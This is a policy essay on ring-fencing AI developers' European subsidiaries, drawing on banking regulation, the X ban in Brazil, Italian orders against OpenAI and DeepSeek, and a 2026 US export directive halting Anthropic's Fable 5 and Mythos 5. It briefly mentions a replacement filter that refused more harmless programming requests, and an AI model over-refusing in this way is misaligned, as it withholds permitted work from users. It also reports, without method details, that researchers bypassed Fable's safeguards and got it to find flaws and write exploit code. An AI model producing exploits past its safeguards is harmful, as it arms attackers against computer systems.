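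Icesave was a branch, so there was no such company to sell or wind up. Instead, at 10.10 that morning, the Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, because it feared that an emergency law passed in Iceland the day before would put British creditors behind others. HM Treasury's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2008), issued nine days later, shows how blunt the freeze was. The freeze bound people in Britain and British nationals abroad, but not the bank's head office, which remained free to act in Iceland. On 13 October the Treasury had to license the London branch to carry on ordinary business, because the freeze covered the branch's own money.

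The Icelanders resented the anti-terrorism law for a long time. The following spring, their ambassador sent nearly 1,400 letters about it to members of both Houses of Parliament, according to the Government of Iceland (2009).

Britain stopped both businesses, so it did not need a subsidiary to do so. The subsidiary let officials use a procedure designed for the purpose, keep the accounts open under a new owner and avoid a diplomatic quarrel over that part of the rescue. Having a subsidiary also limited what the parent could take out beforehand. An AI regulator would get less from the same procedure. ING could take over Kaupthing's savers because a deposit at one bank is much like a deposit at another, but a rival developer that took over Larkfield's customers would have to give them a different model.

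Much of Icesave's daily work was also done in Britain. Heritable's staff ran the accounts and a building society in Newcastle did the computing, but neither could do much about money that had already gone abroad. A busy office in Dublin could be just as powerless over a model that runs in San Francisco. City A.M.'s *Turner* reports that Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, later wanted host countries to receive full information about the entire group and to be able to restrict a branch when the home regulator failed to deal with the branch's weaknesses.

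### The office that X closed

A court can put pressure on a company through people at its local subsidiary, but only until the company closes the subsidiary. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X to block accounts he accused of spreading disinformation. X resisted, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. It kept the service running from abroad.

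Brazilian law requires foreign companies that do business there to have a representative. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block X nationwide. People who reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, faced fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service that belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to cover unpaid fines owed by X, which Musk also owns. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers, but later complied.

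For a short time in September, many Brazilians could use X despite the block, after it changed the company that carried its traffic. But X had lost one of its largest markets, and it eventually named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines. Moraes let it return on 8 October, 39 days after the block began.

If Brazil had required a ring-fenced subsidiary, X could not have shut it overnight, because X would have had servers, staff and capital to dispose of. But Moraes treated X and Starlink as parts of one economic group, although they were separate companies with different shareholders. This makes fines easier to collect, but it is the opposite of ring-fencing, because a subsidiary's money is not set aside for its own customers if a court can take it for what a sister company did.

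### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI had a representative in Europe but no European office. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026, long after OpenAI had changed the service in response to the halt.

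The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025 was less successful. The companies behind DeepSeek had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but DeepSeek had published its models' weights, and CEPS points out that anyone could still download them from sites such as Hugging Face. CEPS wants the EU to impose duties on the sites that distribute these files.

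Neither company had an Italian subsidiary, so that cannot explain why they responded differently to the Garante. OpenAI wanted to sell in Europe and ran its model only on servers it controlled. DeepSeek had less to lose, and its weights were already public. An Italian subsidiary of DeepSeek would have given the Garante a local company to fine, but it could not have recalled the copies of the weights.

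### The directive of 12 June 2026

The fastest halt so far came from a developer's home government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

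An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes the main passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a country, to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain what the danger was.

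The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. It therefore switched both models off for everybody that evening and left its older ones, including Opus 4.8, running. An order from Brussels to stop serving people in the EU would be much easier to obey, because it would depend on users' location rather than their nationality.

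David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its own tests, it later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it specified which models it had tried, and others could check the result.

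Customers in Europe lost the models because of an order that had received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the other departments that normally review export licences had not reviewed the letter, and that the rules did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied that a telephone call had prompted it, and said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating whole companies, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI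 models*).

The US government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests.

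The US government thus got a worldwide halt in an evening and a list of concessions in 18 days, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September just to test Mythos 5. The US government could do this without owning or licensing any part of Anthropic because the company, its staff and its founders were all subject to American courts. No subsidiary could give the EU the same power over them.

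### Is using a model an export?

The halt worked because Anthropic obeyed at once, though the order may have gone beyond what the law allows. Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these powers against all foreigners, regardless of country or purpose.

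The harder problem is whether someone abroad who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

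The government could answer that users can copy a model indirectly through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules already deal with a similar case. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in America can count as an export, while giving him the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay therefore doubts that the mere possibility of distillation is enough.

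Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible legal framework. He suggests an answer that helps somebody build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but whether it would justify blocking all answers depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access within the export rules, which would hardly be necessary if the government already had that power.

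No court has settled this question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### A copy in Dublin

Suppose Larkfield had released Fable, a European law had already required Larkfield Ireland to hold its own copy, and that copy had reached Dublin before the letter arrived. Could the Irish company lawfully have carried on?

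Model weights fit into export law much more easily than a model's answers do. Rozenshtein calls the weights the technology itself, and a Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send those of the largest closed models abroad (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025)). The Trump administration dropped that rule, so a copy sent to Dublin on 9 June might have left America legally. Nothing more could be sent there after 12 June, because the American definition of a foreign person includes companies incorporated abroad. That would cover Larkfield Ireland, even with an American parent.

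American export rules also follow American technology after it has left the country, which is why the letter mentioned re-exports and transfers within a country. Larkfield Ireland's position would have depended on what it did next:

- Keeping the copy on its servers would probably have been lawful, since nothing would have moved.
- Sending a spare copy to a data centre in Frankfurt would have been a re-export, and would have needed a licence.
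- Letting a Polish engineer in Dublin work on the weights might have needed one too, because the rules can treat the release of technology to a national of a third country as a re-export.
- Answering customers would have been lawful on the bureau's older view, in which remote use is no export. On the letter's view it would have broken the rules with nearly every customer, since nearly all of them were foreign.

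The Irish company could have added that Lutnick had written only to its parent. That would have delayed matters very little, because he could then have written to the subsidiary. The bureau also tends to disregard separate incorporation. In May 2026 it confirmed that licence rules for advanced chips apply to subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary is, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That guidance concerns foreign parents, but the bureau would probably not give a subsidiary's separateness more weight if the parent were in San Francisco.

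In practice the parent, facing criminal penalties, would tell Dublin to stop. A European law could forbid the Irish directors to obey, and the EU already has a statute that bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Large European firms left Iran anyway after 2018 because they feared for their American business. Larkfield Ireland would be far more exposed, because it would run on chips of American design and need its parent for every later model. In November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to close a loophole for customers who already face restrictions, so an ordinary Irish company has no immediate reason to worry. But the American government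 could also use its control over who may use chips in foreign data centres to put pressure on the subsidiary.

The independent copy might have given Europeans access to the newest model for up to 18 more days, if the directors had been willing to take the risk and their lawyers had been right. Customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The case for a copy would be stronger if a cut-off lasted a year or covered all of a developer's models.

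The case for ring-fencing would be weaker if the American government was right about the danger. Anthropic developed its new filter over two weeks with American officials, and the Dublin subsidiary would have kept running the version without it. Anyone who wanted to use the Amazon technique could have turned to that version. A ring-fence that keeps the model running in Europe despite a foolish order to stop would also keep it running despite a sensible one. One government can halt the model everywhere while one parent controls every copy, but three governments would have to agree if three regions each ran an independent copy.

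### What the copy adds to the risk of theft

Larkfield Ireland would have held more than the public product. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Many of Fable's safeguards are separate, smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers, while others come from training the model itself to refuse. Anyone who stole Fable's weights could run them without the filters and would have something close to Mythos.

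If thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the sites are independent, a second site raises the yearly chance of theft to about 4%. A third raises it to nearly 6%. These numbers are invented, and a new site might well be less secure than the old one. If the chance were 2% in San Francisco and 5% in Dublin, the chance of theft from at least one of them would be about 7%.

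This overstates the change if Larkfield already runs its model in Dublin, because a ring-fencing law then adds no new site. The law does change who can unlock the copy. Larkfield could store the weights in encrypted form and release the key from San Francisco each time the servers start, so that stolen disks would be useless and headquarters could cut Dublin off at any moment. An independent copy, which would have let Dublin carry on after 12 June, needs keys in Dublin and people who can use them without asking anybody. Spies could bribe or trick those people, and a break-in at the Irish office might be enough to steal a usable copy.

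Larkfield Ireland and the AI Office could each keep half of the key, so that no single employee could unlock the model. But the US government would be unlikely to license this, because it would give the AI Office half the key to a model that the US had forbidden foreigners to use.

A regulator that only wants to be able to stop the model doesn't need an independent copy of it. It would be enough to run the model on Dublin servers that either the Irish company or its San Francisco parent can switch off, and to bar Larkfield from answering European requests from anywhere else once the AI Office has ordered a halt. The regulator would still depend on Larkfield to obey that ban, or on internet providers to enforce it.

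## What separate capital would pay for

If a law made Larkfield Ireland hold its own capital, the money could pay fines, compensate people whom the model harms, or keep the service running while customers move elsewhere. A regulator wouldn't need that money to have a model switched off. Banks can estimate the losses they hold capital against fairly well, but an AI developer can estimate only some of its losses.

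### What banks must place abroad

Capital absorbs a bank's losses, as when Alder Portugal's €80 million covered €50 million of bad loans. It also puts the owners' money at risk, which gives them a reason to turn down loans that will probably go wrong. Regulators can judge how much is enough because a bank makes thousands of similar loans and has records of how many borrowers defaulted in good and bad years. Under international rules, big banks that use their own risk models are meant to hold enough capital to cover loan losses in all but one year in a thousand.

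In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agreed that the world's most important banks must also issue long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares. Capital and this debt together make up a bank's "total loss-absorbing capacity", which since 2022 has had to be at least 18% of its assets, with riskier assets counted for more.

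The Financial Stability Board's *Guiding Principles on the Internal Total Loss-absorbing Capacity of G-SIBs* (2016) calls for large foreign subsidiaries to hold 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing capacity they would need if they stood alone. The host regulator picks the figure after consulting the home regulator. Alder Portugal is far too small for the rule to apply, but if it did, and the subsidiary's €1 billion of loans counted in full, it would need €180 million by itself, so the Portuguese regulator would require between €135 million and €162 million. Alder could keep the other €18 million to €45 million in Toronto and send it wherever it was needed.

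The parent in Toronto pays for its support in advance by buying most of the debt from Alder Portugal in good times. If Alder Portugal comes close to failing, the Portuguese regulator cancels the debt or converts it into shares, with Canada's consent where the rules require that. Toronto takes the loss and Alder Portugal stays open. The Board hoped that hosts with this assurance would see less need to ring-fence.

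It only partly worked. The Financial Stability Board's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019) concluded that hosts would accept a figure near 75% only if they were confident of receiving the rest in a crisis, and that nobody had built a dependable way to deliver it. Some countries had fixed their percentage in regulation, which left little to negotiate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that banks had asked the Board to limit the requirement to the low end of the range, and that the Board did not do so.

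### Switzerland and UBS

Switzerland is dealing with the opposite problem, the danger that foreign subsidiaries pose to their parent. In September 2025 its government, the Federal Council, proposed that UBS's Swiss parent bank fund its foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital, meaning shareholders' money in the strictest sense. The extra capital would be held in Switzerland. The proposal followed the 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse, which UBS took over.

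About 45% of the value of UBS's foreign subsidiaries now has core capital behind it, and the parent can borrow the rest. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026) describes what happens if the subsidiaries lose $10 billion in value in a crisis. The parent's core capital falls by $10 billion but its capital requirement falls by only $4.5 billion, so the remaining $5.5 billion has to come from the capital behind its other business. By the same calculation, the shortfall would be $2 billion with 80% backing, $1 billion with 90%, and nothing with 100%.

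The gap matters most when a troubled bank wants to sell a foreign subsidiary to save itself. Selling below the recorded value would weaken the parent further, and the government argues that this prevented Credit Suisse from recovering on its own. The government also considered making UBS split off its American business, which would have been much closer to a ring-fence, but rejected the idea as a disproportionate intrusion on economic freedom.

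The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) put the increase in UBS's capital requirement at about $20 billion, but the shortfall at only about $9 billion, because UBS already held more than the minimum. Two experts hired by the government estimated that each extra $10 billion would cost UBS $320 million a year if investors accept smaller returns from a safer bank, and $560 million if they don't.

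UBS estimates that 90% capital backing for its foreign subsidiaries would add $16 billion to its requirement, bringing the total increase since it bought Credit Suisse to $33 billion, with yearly costs of about $2.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). UBS called the original plan disproportionate and out of line with other countries' rules, and said its requirements would be at least 50% higher than its competitors' (Wealth and Society, *UBS backs financial stability but flags risks of proposed capital rules*). Martin, a Swiss National Bank official, replied that UBS would rank among the best-capitalised global banks on one measure and about average on another, Swissinfo reported. The Swiss National Bank (2026) supports full backing.

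UBS also wanted to meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, whose holders lose their money if the bank gets into serious trouble. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called that compromise "bearable" (Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026)). The government objected that such bonds absorb losses only when a bank is already close to failing, which is too late to help it recover by selling subsidiaries.

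On 23 September 2026 the upper house rejected full backing by 23 to 22 and chose 90% instead, by 29 to 16. On 24 November a lower-house committee also chose 90%, by 13 to 12, with a large minority preferring 80% (Colliander, 2026, *Bakslag för UBS*). The full lower house should vote in December. If it chooses a different figure, the bill goes back to the upper house, which would delay a decision into 2027. The Social Democrats have hinted at a referendum if parliament softens the rules. The government plans to phase the requirement in over seven years.

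A law on AI subsidiaries would have to guard against the same kind of borrowing. Suppose Larkfield, Inc. borrows €500 million and uses it to buy new shares in Larkfield Ireland. The Irish accounts now show €500 million of capital, but the group can't absorb any more losses than before, because it also has €500 million more debt. If Larkfield Ireland paid the money out to people harmed by a model, Larkfield, Inc. would still owe its lenders in full. European victims would be better protected, but the company that does the training and safety testing would be financially weaker.

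### FTX Japan's customers

Keeping customers' assets separate in a local subsidiary can work. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 after passing its customers' money to a sister trading firm. Its Japanese subsidiary had its own customers and a strict local regulator. After big thefts from exchanges in 2014 and 2018, Japan had required exchanges to hold customers' cash in trust and to keep customers' cryptocurrency separate from their own, with nearly all of the customers' holdings offline.

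On 10 November 2022, the day before the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States, Japanese regulators ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan joined the American bankruptcy, but its lawyers concluded that the customers' holdings did not belong to the bankrupt estate. Customers could withdraw their actual coins from 21 February 2023. Most FTX customers elsewhere waited until 2025 or later, and the American court valued their claims at the depressed prices of November 2022.

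The three-month wait was partly technical, because customers had to move their balances to the platform of Liquid, a Japanese exchange that FTX had bought, before they could withdraw anything.

FTX Japan's customers got their money back because it was already theirs and the exchange had kept it separate. The company's own capital played little part. Larkfield Ireland could similarly protect customers who pay in advance by holding their unused credit in trust and letting them download their files. But someone harmed by a model next year has no account to segregate today, so only capital, insurance or another party's promise to pay can protect them.

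### The bills an AI subsidiary might face

Suppose Larkfield's worldwide turnover has grown to €30 billion. The maximum AI Act fine would then be 3% of that, or €900 million. Larkfield Ireland's €50 million of capital would cover less than 6% of the fine, even though it is more than a hundred times OpenAI Ireland's net assets at the end of 2024.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the fine would normally fall on Larkfield, Inc., which trains the model and puts its name on it, while the Irish money legally belongs to Larkfield Ireland. The Commission might ask an Irish court for Larkfield, Inc.'s shares in Larkfield Ireland, but those are worth only what the Irish business would fetch without its parent. Requiring Larkfield Ireland to hold €900 million against a possible fine would be easy to write into law, since the maximum is known, but the same money would then have to cover both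 victims and fines.

The cost of a safe shutdown is the easiest to estimate. Larkfield Ireland spends €2 million a day and takes in €1.5 million. Suppose the AI Office wants it to close over 90 days so that hospitals and other customers can move to another supplier. It would spend €180 million. If its income fell steadily to zero, it would receive €67.5 million, leaving a gap of €112.5 million. With €50 million, it would run out of money after about 53 days. A regulator could reasonably demand the remaining €62.5 million in cash or safe bonds.

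The capital needed for damages is much harder to set. Suppose an accident would cost European hospitals and patients €1 billion. If its chance is 1% a year, the bankers' standard of covering losses in all but one year in a thousand would require Larkfield Ireland to hold the whole €1 billion. If the chance is 0.05%, or one year in two thousand, the same standard would require nothing for it. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a model released three months ago. A regulator would have to choose a number on other grounds, such as what the company can afford, and should say so.

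### Companies too poor to be deterred

Capital might also make a developer more careful. Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor, explained in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that a company will take too little care if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. It weighs the cost of precautions only against what it could lose itself.

Suppose a filter costing €5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the €1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It would save €10 million a year on average, so society should want it, and a company liable for the full €1 billion would buy it. If Larkfield Ireland were the only company liable, it could lose at most its €50 million. The filter would save it 1% of that, or €500,000 a year on average, so it would do better not to buy it.

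With A standing for the assets it could lose, the company buys the filter only if

0.01 × A > €5 million

which means that A must exceed €500 million. So capital can fall well short of the possible harm and still encourage care. The result depends on the legal rule as well. Under strict liability, which the calculation above assumes, a company pays for an accident even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, so buying the filter removes its entire liability. It then saves 2% of A and buys the filter if A is above €250 million. Shavell showed that the negligence rule generally copes better with companies that can't pay.

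This suggests how ring-fencing could make matters worse. If a new law made Larkfield Ireland responsible for harm in Europe instead of Larkfield, Inc., limited liability would cut the money at stake from the wealth of the whole group to €50 million. The regulator would gain a local company to deal with but lose most of the deterrent. To avoid this, the law would need to make the Irish company liable in addition to its parent.

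One reply to Shavell's argument is that companies have more to lose than their capital. If Larkfield earns €300 million a year in Europe and a serious accident would close that market to it, it has an excellent reason to buy a €5 million filter, whatever is on the Irish balance sheet. This holds for a company with good prospects, but one that is running out of money, and would lose everything anyway if its next model disappointed, has much less reason for caution. The same is true of banks, and supervisors worry most about a bank's capital when it is in that position.

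The people who decide whether to build the filter also work in San Francisco. Capital held in Dublin affects their decision only to the extent that the parent company cares about losing it.

### When EU law makes a parent pay

EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one unit. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to control its conduct, so the Commission can fine both and collect from either. The parent can try to rebut this presumption but rarely succeeds. Data protection law partly follows this approach. The maximum GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, as the Court explained in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), but the fine falls on the company responsible for the data.

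The AI Act fines the "provider" of a general-purpose model, up to a ceiling based on the provider's worldwide turnover. It has no express rule that makes a parent pay for its subsidiary. This causes no trouble while Larkfield, Inc. is the provider, but a carelessly written ring-fencing law might make Larkfield Ireland the provider instead. If the Irish company's own turnover were €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million, the lowest the Act allows it to be. The Commission would argue, by analogy with competition law, that the whole group's turnover counts, and might well win. A legislator could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that specifies whose turnover counts.

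Victims may have another claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Makers must compensate individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data caused by a defective product, and victims do not have to prove negligence. When the maker is outside the EU, victims can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative, so Larkfield Ireland would probably be liable alongside its parent. The directive does not cover a firm's lost profits, so a firm would have to rely on its contract, which may be with Larkfield Ireland alone and may limit what it can recover.

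The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their case, but abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

Victims who win damages against Larkfield, Inc. in a European court can collect more easily than the Commission can collect a fine, because most American states will enforce a foreign judgment for compensation if the proceedings were fair. Enforcement can still take years. Local capital would let victims collect sooner, up to the amount held.

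### Insurance and guarantees

A company that can't pay for an accident also has little reason to insure against it, because most of the benefit would go to the victims. With the filter in place, the fair price of cover for the €1 billion accident is 1% of €1 billion, or €10 million a year. Larkfield Ireland's own expected loss is only €500,000, so it would not buy the policy unless the law required it. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory, as the EU does for cars.

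Compulsory insurance can also restore the incentive to be careful, if the insurer can check what the company does. The fair premium would be €20 million without the filter and €10 million with it, so Larkfield Ireland would spend €5 million on the filter to save €10 million on the premium. An insurer that could not tell whether the filter worked would charge the same either way, and the company would have no reason to install it. The insurer would therefore need much the same access to models and test results that the AI Office has struggled to get.

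In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI carry liability insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed directive, which it later abandoned. The limit would have suited small-scale harm, such as injuries from a faulty medical device, better than large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack on a hundred hospitals.

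Nuclear accidents are closer to the second kind. An American law of 1957, the Price-Anderson Act, caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance it can obtain. Kierans and colleagues credit the cap with ensuring quick payment, but note that the damage could far exceed the money available. AI insurers would start with less information, since they have few past accidents to study. One flaw could also produce claims from every customer on the same day, which is the kind of risk insurers like least. In many European countries, a company also cannot insure itself against a regulator's fine.

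How much cover a developer needs depends on whether it must pay when somebody misuses its model. Kierans and colleagues think it should, on the same principle that makes a nuclear operator liable for what third parties do if its security was inadequate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse if they opted into certification by private bodies that the government authorises. A hospital that lost €1 billion to criminals using Larkfield's model might then have no claim against a certified Larkfield. Larkfield's capital and insurance requirements could be much lower, and the certifier would have to provide much of the pressure to take care.

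A parent guarantee is cheaper than either capital or insurance. Larkfield, Inc. would promise in writing to pay whatever Larkfield Ireland owed to victims, and would pay nothing until there was a claim. Victims could then draw on the wealth of the whole group, which undoes the effect of limited liability. But Tarullo's complaint about parent banks applies, because a parent may be unable to keep its promise in a crisis. If Larkfield, Inc. went bankrupt, European victims would have to claim alongside its ordinary creditors.

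A bank in Europe could back part of the promise. Under a letter of credit, the bank agrees to pay up to a fixed sum when the regulator presents the required documents, and then recovers the money from Larkfield, Inc. The bank would charge a yearly fee and monitor the developer's finances closely, which the AI Office is not equipped to do.

| | If the parent refuses to pay | If the parent is bankrupt | Limit |
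|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in Dublin | Money is available | Money is available | The capital held |
| Insurance | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | The policy limit and its exclusions |
| Parent guarantee | Victims must sue, perhaps in America | Victims recover only a share | The parent's wealth |
| Letter of credit | Bank pays | Bank pays | The agreed sum |

In an ordinary year, a parent guarantee and some insurance would probably serve European victims better than €50 million of capital, because they would make far more money available. Capital is better for the shutdown, when staff and electricity bills have to be paid within days and can't wait for a court or an insurer. In the example, that would mean €112.5 million held in Dublin, a letter of credit for a first round of compensation, and a guarantee from the San Francisco parent for the rest. Only the €112.5 million calls for a subsidiary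 with its own money, and even that could be held as a deposit in a European bank instead.

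## What ring-fencing costs, and whether it splits safety practice

British banks spent about £2.9 billion restructuring to comply with the country's ring-fencing law, and they estimate the continuing cost at about £1.5 billion a year. A developer like OpenAI, which spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, could probably afford something similar. A ring-fence that kept specialists in one region from helping those in another would matter more for safety than the expense. British banking rules have kept some staff apart in this way, and in July 2026 the regulator proposed abolishing those rules.

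### Britain's retail ring-fence

Britain's ring-fencing of banks separates activities instead of countries, so it is an imperfect guide to regional AI subsidiaries, but its costs are unusually well documented. After the 2008 crisis, the government asked a commission under the economist Sir John Vickers how to keep taxpayers from paying for bank failures. Clifford Chance's *UK Independent Commission on Banking Publishes Final Report* (2011) reports that the commission recommended that banks move their British retail business into separate subsidiaries by early 2019 and hold more capital than the new international rules required. The commission expected the whole package to cost banks between £4 billion and £7 billion a year before tax, according to City A.M.'s *Banks to take £7bn hit from Vickers reforms*.

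Parliament passed the law in 2013 and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. Any bank with more than £25 billion of deposits from households and small businesses had to put them in a "ring-fenced body", which could not trade for its own profit or lend to most other financial firms. The ring-fenced body could deal with the rest of its group only on commercial terms. Five groups now have a ring-fenced body: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

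The law also required an independent review, and a panel chaired by Keith Skeoch delivered it in March 2022. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022) compared the Treasury's forecasts with what the banks reported:

| | Treasury forecast | Banks' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up, once | £0.5 billion to £3.0 billion | £2.9 billion |
| Running, each year | £1.8 billion to £3.9 billion | £1.5 billion |

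Setting up the ring-fence cost nearly as much as the Treasury had feared, while running it cost less than the Treasury's lowest estimate. The comparison is rough because the banks supplied their own figures and had trouble separating the cost of ring-fencing from that of ordinary business. Operations made up £0.5 billion of the yearly cost. The other £1 billion came from things like missed business and less efficient use of capital, which depend on what the banks think they would have earned otherwise.

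The Skeoch panel thought that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks safer and easier to supervise, and it found no banks getting round the rules. These benefits did not extend to the companies outside the fence, which also do things the economy depends on, such as investment banking for large firms, and were more likely than the retail banks to run short of cash in a severe crisis. *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023) reaches a similar result using a Bank of England model. In the model, the fence shields retail banks from trouble at other banks but lowers the total value of the banking system's equity (Central Banking, *Ring-fencing protects retail banks, but lowers total equity value*).

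Ring-fencing an AI developer's European subsidiary could have the same weakness. It might make Larkfield Ireland more resilient without making the San Francisco laboratory any safer. If the law also required Larkfield to move some of its best safety staff to Dublin, the laboratory could become less safe.

The British rules also restricted harmless customers. High-street mortgage brokers counted as financial institutions, and one small business lost access to a basic savings account because of that classification. Banks then dropped some services that the law allowed, to save on compliance costs. The panel recommended keeping the ring-fence for now, but expected it to become less useful as the authorities got better at dealing with failing banks.

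### Sharing staff but not money

In February 2025 the government loosened the rules by raising the threshold to £35 billion of deposits and exempting retail banks that do very little trading. In May 2026 HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) proposed loosening them further by letting ring-fenced banks do some otherwise forbidden business, worth up to 10% of their risk-weighted loans and similar assets. The Treasury thought this could release up to £80 billion of financing for businesses and infrastructure. The necessary bill had passed the Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

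Some banks had asked to go further and lend retail deposits to the rest of the group without holding capital against the risk. The Treasury refused because the retail bank and the rest of the group would then depend more on each other's money, making it harder to keep basic banking going if either failed. Even some banks worried that depositors would lose confidence in the ring-fence.

The authorities were much more relaxed about staff and computers. Since 2019, a ring-fenced bank has not been allowed to receive regular services from the rest of its group, except from another ring-fenced company or one that only provides services. *CP10/26* (2026), a consultation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates Britain's large banks, gives examples of the difficulties this caused. Junior lawyers could not work for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group. Market-risk experts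 outside the ring-fence could not help the retail bank, which may need them for simple hedging. The ban covered property management as well as services that might endanger deposits.

The regulator therefore proposed to delete the ban. Other rules now require banks to keep critical services running if another part of the group fails, mostly through contracts that remain in force after a failure. A group company that provides those services must also hold enough cash to cover two months of its overheads. In *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules*, the law firm Linklaters called the proposed deletion the most operationally significant reform of the regime since it began. The consultation closed on 14 October, and the regulator plans to finalise the new rules in 2027.

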